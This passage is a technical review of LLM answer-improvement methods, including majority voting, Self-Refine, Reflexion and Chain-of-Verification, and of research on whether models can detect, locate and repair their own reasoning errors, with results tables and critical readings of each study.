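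More recent models make fewer mistakes, but they can make the same ones consistently. Bahuguna describes an October 2026 paper by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, who asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings. The models got about nine in ten right, but 60% of their errors were on questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed across wordings. So the hypothesis describes a real tendency that a plain vote can benefit from, but near-unanimity on a hard question is poor evidence that the answer is right.

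### Voting with reasoning models

A reasoning model may already compare several approaches before it answers, so taking a vote could help less. Althoubi tested this with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought using the same weights. Each version answered every question eight times.

Althoubi first measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a question has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the particular answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random match is

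$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the samples 24, 18, 24, 12 and 24, the two wrong answers, 18 and 12, differ, so $C$ is 0. For 18, 18, 24, 18 and 24, all three wrong answers are 18, so $C$ is 1. Reasoning raised $C$ in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, $C$ rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When the models reasoned and still got a question wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes voting less effective.

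But they also got fewer questions wrong. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On the other questions, a vote is nearly always right anyway.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, across all eight models in the study, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but reasoning models gained fewer points because they made fewer errors to begin with.

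Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, examined the errors that remain after voting. For each of 150 recent competition problems, they sampled 16 responses from three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

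They then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the vote's answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and never when they required seven to agree. On most of the questions the vote had got wrong, the new responses did not agree on any answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. With a threshold of six, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. However, a program's output is external feedback, and the experiment did not show whether the improvement came from running the code or from approaching the problem differently.

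The same tokens could also be used for one longer chain of thought. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares the options in a simplified mathematical model, where a single agent's failure rate falls as it thinks longer but never drops below 8%. With the same budget, voting did better than one long attempt when the correlation between samples was 0 or 0.2, and worse when it was 0.5 or 0.8. These results are calculated rather than measured, but they show why Althoubi's finding about coinciding errors matters when deciding how to use a token budget.

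### Right once and right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on many questions or always on a few, and voting helps only with the occasional failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this distinction. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. Each family's original prompt was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

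The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required success across repeated tries and related versions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently reached 80 points. Part of any such gap comes from requiring several successes instead of one, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each try will get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time.

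Voting could nearly eliminate failures of that kind. If each sample is right with probability 0.97, a vote among five is wrong less than once in a thousand questions. Voting would not help when the model misreads a picture every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

Earlier results on mathematical questions about images were mixed. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) compared a vote with a single chain of thought on MathVista. The vote raised the accuracy of three small open models by between 8.5 and 10.4 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 84.8%, lost half a point. GPT-4o mini gained only 2.4 points. It started at 65.9%, lower than one of the open models, so a lack of room to improve can't explain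 its small gain. It may have repeated the same mistakes across samples more often than the open models did.

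## Criticising and rewriting an answer

If a model misreads a question the same way every time, voting among its answers can't correct the mistake, but a critique might. In 2023, several groups built methods based on this idea and reported large gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues re-ran some of the experiments under stricter conditions, and the gains on reasoning tasks disappeared.

### One round of the loop

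Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model $M$ with three prompts, for the first answer, the feedback and the rewrite. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the current answer and $\Vert$ means that one text follows another, the steps are

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \Vert x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \Vert x \Vert y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \Vert x \Vert y_0 \Vert fb_0 \Vert \dots \Vert y_t \Vert fb_t)$$

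The feedback step uses only the current answer, while the rewrite step also uses every earlier answer and critique, which should make the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

Each prompt contains worked examples. The feedback examples show criticism that points to a particular phrase and proposes a change. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, the feedback should both identify the code as slow and propose using $n(n+1)/2$, which gives the sum without a loop.

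In one of the paper's examples, a conversation about hobbies, someone says they are very interested in playing table tennis. The first reply is that this sounds like fun, that the person replying isn't very good at it, and that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. In the feedback step, the model rates this reply from 1 to 3 on ten qualities and gives a reason for each rating. The reply gets 3 for being relevant, consistent, safe and fluent, 2 for being engaging and for understanding the user, and 1 for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific, for a total of 20 out of 30. One comment is that the reply contains no information about the sport or how to play it. In the rewrite, the model calls table tennis a great hobby, asks whether the other person has ever tried it, and recommends beginners' tutorials on YouTube.

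The new reply fixes the faults identified in the critique. It is debatable whether the reply is better, since someone very interested in playing has quite possibly tried it.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. The software normally returns the last version, but later versions are not always better. In one attempt to invent an acronym, the total score went from 11 to 17, then to 12, then back to 17, as the model improved one quality and made another worse. For tasks like this, the software returns the version with the highest score, so the model's judgement both guides the rewriting and determines the final answer.

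Using one model in all three roles requires no training and no second system, but the model has to be capable enough for each role. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often failed to write feedback in the required format, or repeated its old answer instead of revising it. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revisions instead, Vicuna's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, still well below the 75% or so that ChatGPT scored by itself.

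### Lessons carried into the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start again instead of editing its answer. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure a third component writes a short lesson to memory. The next attempt includes that lesson in the prompt. The memory usually holds one to three lessons, and the model's weights don't change.

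In a text-based simulation of a household, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. After the attempt failed, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. Since it again took the mug first, the useful part of what it wrote was probably the lamp's location, not the conclusion that it should have looked for the lamp first.

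With this method the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated trials, but it had a good deal of outside help in recognising failure. The simulation signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

The model had even more outside help on HotpotQA, where a program compared each answer with the correct one. The model retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall. Given the relevant passages, GPT-4's score rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. In control experiments, retrying without reflection solved none of the questions that had failed the first time, and writing a lesson gained 8 points over only showing the model its previous attempt. So a written lesson may help once something else has established that the answer is wrong.

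For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests and the software ran them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on another set, MBPP. The model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed all of them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues then removed one component at a time on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

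| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Tests, no written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| Tests and written reflection | 68% |

Reflection without tests is the version closest to intrinsic self-correction, and it was the only one that did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the model couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

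### Checking questions that hide the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced a general critique with factual questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose errors in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft.

When someone asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT's draft included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. In response to checking questions about where each of them was born, the model answered Chicago, Queens and Boston. It then kept Trump in the final list and dropped the other two.

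The important design choice is what the model can see while it answers. A model that has its own false statement in front of it tends to repeat the statement, so in the better versions the prompt contains the checking question but not the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared these versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, using an automatic fact-checker:

| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography |
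|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was true. For example, it was better to ask where Clinton was born than whether she was born in New York.

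Much of the improvement came from deleting content. On 56 questions that asked for lists of people, the best version raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct ones also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct content. Multiplying the figures in the table gives a drop from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5. Deletion doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the method also found more of the correct answers on questions with several short answers.

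Chain-of-Verification succeeds where a general critique often fails, perhaps because the model checks each claim separately. Only 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model had stored facts it wasn't using when it wrote a list. Kamoi and colleagues accept Chain-of-Verification as a rare case of successful intrinsic correction, and explain it by the kind of answer involved. A list can be split into separate claims, and checking each one is clearly easier than writing the list. Many tasks can't be split this way. In a mathematics problem, for example, each step usually depends on the one before.

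However, the comparison was with single responses, so it doesn't show whether using the same computation to generate extra samples would have removed as many errors.

### Where Self-Refine's 20 points came from

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. In sentiment reversal, the model rewrites a review to make a positive one negative or the reverse. In constrained writing, it has to fit 20 to 30 given words into a sentence. The scores before and after refinement were:

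| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Code speed | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
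| Constrained writing | Words included | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

(The ChatGPT column refers to gpt-3.5-turbo, which Huang and colleagues call GPT-3.5.)

The mean of the 21 differences is 18.7 points, so the headline average is arithmetically sound. But only the mathematics task measures whether answers are accurate, and the gains there were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Anyone who read only the headline average would expect a model that solves 75% of its problems to reach about 95%.

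The preference scores, unlike the other scores, are margins between two outputs. A judge, GPT-4 in this table, compared the first output with the refined one and chose the better. GPT-4's 49-point gain in dialogue therefore means that the refined reply won 74.6% of the comparisons and the first reply 25.4%, though the first reply might have been perfectly good. People who compared a sample of GPT-4's replies preferred the refined one in 54% of cases and the first in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 36% and 23%. People also preferred the refined replies, though by smaller margins, so the improvement wasn't just a model's bias towards its own style.

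Two controls help show what the critique contributed. The first varied the feedback. For sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without feedback. For code speed, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. In the second, ChatGPT wrote four drafts without feedback, and people still preferred the refined output to all four.

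ChatGPT's feedback explains the mathematics result. In 94% of cases the feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the solutions were wrong. Even if ChatGPT objected only to wrong solutions, it must have approved about three-quarters of the wrong ones. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to identify which solutions needed revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.8%. An appendix also shows accuracy rising from 71.3% to 76.2% over four rounds, but the correct answers controlled that loop too.

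Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains. Besides GSM8K, these were CommonSenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options, and HotpotQA, on which the models had to recall the facts without any documents. The models answered, reviewed their answers and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, nothing told the model whether it was right. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

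| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
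| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | not tested | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | not tested | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | not tested | 37.5 | 36.5 |

This comparison isolates the value of knowing when to stop revising. Every model that Huang and colleagues tested improved on every benchmark with the answer key, but none improved without it.

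Nearly all of GPT-3.5's apparent self-correction on CommonSenseQA could have come from using the answer key to rule out wrong options. The model got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, and its score after self-correction was 89.7%. On the questions it missed, crossing out the wrong option and guessing twice among the other four would find the right answer half the time, which would bring the score to 87.9%.

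Some of the losses are small. After self-correction, GPT-3.5 answered about 16 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo answered three fewer out of 200, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, or 13 questions out of 200. The large losses were Llama 2's on both benchmarks and GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where its accuracy halved after one round.

Huang and colleagues think the collapse happened because the wrong answer options often seem somewhat relevant. For example, when asked what would result from thrusting a sharp sword at someone while fencing, GPT-3.5 correctly chose a puncture wound. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it wrote that fencing swords are usually blunt and changed its answer to "competition", although the question had specified a sharp sword.

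The instruction to find problems invites this kind of objection, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. GPT-4 Turbo lost the least accuracy when asked to verify its answer and explain, ending at 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, each half a point below its starting score. With the same wording, Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K after two rounds. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording, but no version improved accuracy.

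### Debate against a plain vote

An earlier paper reported that multi-agent debate among copies of one model beat a vote, but the debate used more responses than the vote. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all of GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared methods at the same number of responses. A single response scored 76.7%.

| Responses | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no debate yet | 82.5% |
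| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Matching the number of responses separates the effect of reading other answers from the effect of having more of them. A debate begins with three independent answers, and a vote among three scores 82.5%. The six further responses, in which the copies read and criticised one another, added half a point, whereas six more independent answers added 5.7 points. One likely reason is that copies that have read the same answers no longer make independent mistakes. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate improves results as a form of self-consistency rather than through correction.

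### A better first prompt

The third comparison concerns constrained writing, one of the tasks on which Self-Refine did best. The original first prompt included a list of words and some examples, but no clear instruction to use every word. The feedback prompt then required the model to identify any missing words. An improvement could therefore come from the model's criticism of its answer, or just from a clearer statement of the task.

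To separate the two, Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to tell the model to write a paragraph that includes all of the words. With the original prompt, their version of GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after refinement, which took seven calls to the model. With the new instruction, it included 81.8% in one call. Refining these paragraphs with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%.

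The first part of this result is convincing, since one added sentence helped more than the whole loop. The drop to 75.1% is more puzzling, because checking whether a word appears in a text is very easy, and Kamoi and colleagues name constrained writing as a task where self-correction should work well. The drop may have happened because the refinement prompts were designed for single sentences, while the new first prompt was for a paragraph. A feedback prompt designed for paragraphs might have done better.

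### Replies to the negative results

All of these models are old and none was a reasoning model. Later results also differ by task, so the figures don't establish what a current model can do. The arguments about these figures still matter because they concern what kind of judgement is needed to revise an answer.

Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning and allowed that a model may revise well for style or safety, since it can often recognise an inappropriate reply even when it can't find an error in its reasoning. Self-Refine's dialogue results are probably the best support for this view. The first prompt in that experiment already told the model to write a reply that was good in all ten respects, so a missing instruction can't explain the gain as it did in constrained writing. A weaker objection is that Madaan and colleagues found the refined replies generally more elaborate,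 and judges may prefer elaborate replies even when a real conversation would not need them.

Liu and colleagues dispute the reasoning results themselves and attribute them to the prompts and the temperature. A model that gives a 70% probability to the verdict that its answer is right will reject the answer three times in ten at a temperature of 1, but will always keep it at zero. They therefore set the temperature to zero and removed from the prompts any hint that the answer was wrong, along with the words "correct" and "incorrect". On CommonSenseQA, a newer version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.92% before reviewing its answers. Its score fell to 66.34% with the instruction to find problems, and to 72.56% with a prompt that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. With the neutral prompt it scored 76.00%.

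That last gain is one question out of 1,221. Averaged over six benchmarks, the neutral prompt raised the four models' scores by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that a leading prompt causes much of the harm, but much weaker evidence that a neutral one helps. Temperature can't fully explain the harm, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and Llama 2 had some of the worst losses.

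Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But the 3-billion-parameter version started at 85.2% on the same problems, and a model nearly five times larger is unlikely to be worse at grade-school mathematics. The larger model's first answers were probably below its best, perhaps because of a formatting problem. If so, the second pass mostly brought it back to its usual accuracy.

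Missing knowledge, which no amount of review could supply, may explain the results on HotpotQA, where GPT-3.5 had to recall obscure facts and got only 26% right at first. It is a poor explanation for the results on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, so they were within its abilities. And while missing knowledge could explain why revision repaired so few wrong answers, it can't explain why models gave up right ones. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 abandoned at least about half of the correct answers it had just given without help.

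## Finding an error and fixing it

Correcting a wrong answer seems to take three steps. The model has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the faulty step, and repair it. Suppose a model detects 70% of its wrong answers, locates the fault in half of those, and repairs 40% of the faults it locates (all invented numbers). If it corrects answers in no other way, its recovery rate is

$$r = d \times \ell \times f = 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.14$$

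where $d$, $\ell$ and $f$ are the success rates of the three steps. A recovery rate of 14% doesn't reveal which step is at fault. Most of the experiments in the previous section measured only the result, so they can't tell a model that misses its errors from one that notices them and can't fix them.

### Repair when someone else finds the mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding errors separately from fixing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, solve five kinds of puzzle step by step, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, and closing sequences of brackets. For the four kinds other than brackets, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution, and they nearly always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles. The dataset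 has 2,186 solutions.

In one of them, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step but put it back in the fifth and got the right final answer, which shows that a solution containing a mistake can still reach the right answer.

Five models then had to give the number of the first faulty step, or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% overall when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, never got above 24.7%. Performance also varied widely by task. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, it was right on 90.7% of the tracking puzzles but only 10.3% of the logical deduction ones. More elaborate checking also produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes, perhaps because each extra model call could wrongly flag a step.

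To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave a program the true location of the mistake. The program kept the steps before it and had PaLM 2 write the faulty step again at a temperature of 1, trying up to eight times to get a different one. The model then finished the solution at temperature zero. For comparison, the program also did this from a randomly chosen location. The results, in per cent, were:

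| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

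Compared with random locations, the true location raised the recovery rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. Some of that benefit comes from detection, because the true labels also identify which solutions contain a mistake, while the random ones don't. Even with the exact location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so "can correct" overstates the result.

The right answers that were lost came from solutions like the word-sorting example, which contained a mistake but recovered from it. On the tracking puzzles, the rates of fixing wrong answers and losing right ones imply that correction raises accuracy only when it starts below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The rates of losing right answers are rough, since four of the five tasks had only 45 right answers each.

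They also estimated how accurate an error locator must be by mixing true locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right, a higher accuracy than GPT-4 reached overall. A small model trained on four tasks and tested on the fifth beat a prompted PaLM 2 Unicorn in four of five cases, but its accuracy was only 6.0% to 37.7%.

### Can a model find the mistake by itself?

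To repair its answer in that experiment, the model only has to continue from a sound beginning, which takes the same abilities as writing the first answer. It doesn't have to understand what went wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* and ask whether models can find where to restart without help.

One study prompted eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to reason in numbered steps, writing one complete step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model reread its steps and tried to pick the first faulty one. In the comparison condition, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought and quoted the passage it thought was faulty. The models picked a point with no earlier mistake 60% to 80% of the time with numbered steps, and 30% to 45% of the time without them. Restarting from such a point corrected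 the answer two to four times as often as restarting from a point after the first mistake.

That measure is lenient because a model that always picked the first step would score 100%. The larger models weren't doing this, since their choices clustered around the reference location. But the reference came from three other language models, and all three agreed on only 51% of the solutions.

So far an answer key had identified the wrong answers for the models. When the models had to find them on their own, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers, but also about a third of the right ones. Revision corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the initially right ones, so it lowers overall accuracy when the starting accuracy is above about 36%. Asking the model to judge each answer nine times didn't help. Requiring all nine verdicts to be negative reduced the share of right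 answers spoiled to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected to 3.5%.

For these models, detecting an error was a bigger obstacle than locating it. The two can also contradict each other, as when a model judged its answer wrong but then found no mistake in any of its steps. In runs that ended this way, 51.3% of the initially right answers had become wrong. In runs that used up all their rounds, 77.4% had. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the first answer in both cases. With this rule, the method produced a net gain, and it did better than Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on seven of the eight models. They chose the rule after seeing which runs had turned right answers wrong, so it still needs to be tested on new problems.

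### Repairing an error without noticing it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li found a case where the recovery rate exceeded the detection rate, which means that the model corrected some errors it hadn't detected. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and kept the wrong answers. In one condition, Li showed the model its solution and asked whether it was correct. In another, Li told it to check each step and correct any errors. A third condition added the model's own guess at where the error was.

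| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 answers but had detected only 15 errors, so at least 28 of the answers it corrected were ones it had accepted when asked directly. It probably solved those problems again, as GPT-3.5 apparently did when it fixed its gift-bag answer but identified the wrong sentence as the error. To check each step, the model works through the problem again, and if the new working is correct, the new answer replaces the old one. In Li's test, by contrast, GPT-3.5 failed to correct at least 92 of the answers it had called wrong.

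The detection rates are less informative than they look, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers. A model that rejected every solution would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may simply reject solutions more readily than Claude 3 Haiku, whether or not they are correct, just as GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring. The correction rates also leave out any harm to right answers. Li did not have the models solve the problems again without seeing their old solutions, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came from re-solving alone.

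Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. This may be right, but Li's data are a very weak test of it. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model and had the lowest recovery rate, but that rate is five answers out of 30, with a 95% interval of 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The supporting breakdown of error types is also weak. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's figure of 44% for misread problems can't be a share of 30 errors (13 would be 43% and 14 would be 47%), so it must describe some other sample.

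The last column is easier to reconcile with the earlier results. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did worse when the prompt included their own guess at the error's location. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected three more answers with them. Since true locations helped PaLM 2, the guesses plausibly hurt because they were often wrong and directed the models away from the real error. Li did not measure their accuracy.

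### The same error in two places

A model might also detect an error elsewhere but miss it in its own output. Tsui named this the self-correction blind spot in 2025. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises the finding that models can correct an error that seems to come from a user or a tool, but fail to correct the identical error in their own text.

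Tsui took questions with a planted error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition the error was part of the user's message. In the other, the software presented it as the beginning of the model's own response, and the model continued from there. Neither prompt asked for a check. The test covered 14 open models without reasoning training and three sets of problems. The average shares of correct final answers were:

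| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output | Error in the model's output, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot is the proportion of the accuracy in the first condition that disappears in the second:

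$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

For the grade-school averages, this is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The mean across models and problem sets was 64.5%. This figure compares two placements of the same error, so it doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their errors.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" contains no information about the mathematics, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* describes the ability as latent but suppressed, and notes that earlier work had not formally explained why generating a token should make its error harder to detect.

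Part of the gap may arise because a model has to reply to a message but can stop partway through its own response. Several of the models often did stop, returning nothing, and Tsui counted this as a failure to correct. "Wait" makes stopping unnatural. It also hints that the preceding answer is wrong, which was true of every item in this test, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

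Planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch. Silver and colleagues, who planted errors in chains of thought, warn that mistakes written by another model may be unlike those the tested model would write, which could make recovery artificially easy. They suggest planting wrong continuations that the tested model is likely to write.

A revised version of Tsui's work keeps the 64.5% figure and adds a test with natural errors. Three small models received mistakes that they had made and failed to catch, now placed in the user's message. On a set of mathematics problems, they corrected between 6% and 10% of these mistakes. So the blind spot exists for natural errors, but the models still missed most of them when they appeared in the user's message.

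*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review work in a separate session, where it receives the work as outside input, and hypothesizes that this removes the trigger for the blind spot. The paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly, and the results on natural errors suggest that the benefit from removing the trigger could be small.

### Naming an error and getting the answer right

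Chat software labels each part of a conversation with a role, which shows whether it came from the user, the model, a tool, or the system that sets up the conversation. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing these labels without changing the wording affects correction.

The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's thoughts partway through a problem. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct the claim over the next two turns, then told it to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other conditions, the software also repeated it in a user message (with or without "Wait"), as the output of a calculator, or in a system message labelled as memory. The original claim stayed in the model's thoughts,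 so the intervention added a relabelled copy rather than moving the claim.

The test covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 of them, at least one of the new placements significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the false claim. The gain from the best placement ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each problem changes the rate by 3.3 points, so the direction of the larger effects is convincing, but their exact size is uncertain.

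The score counts only answers that explicitly identify the claim as wrong. For two models on arithmetic problems, Chen and colleagues also checked the final answers:

| Model | Where the software repeated the claim | Named the error | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Nowhere | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | User message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% |
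| Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nowhere | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | User message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Calculator output | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

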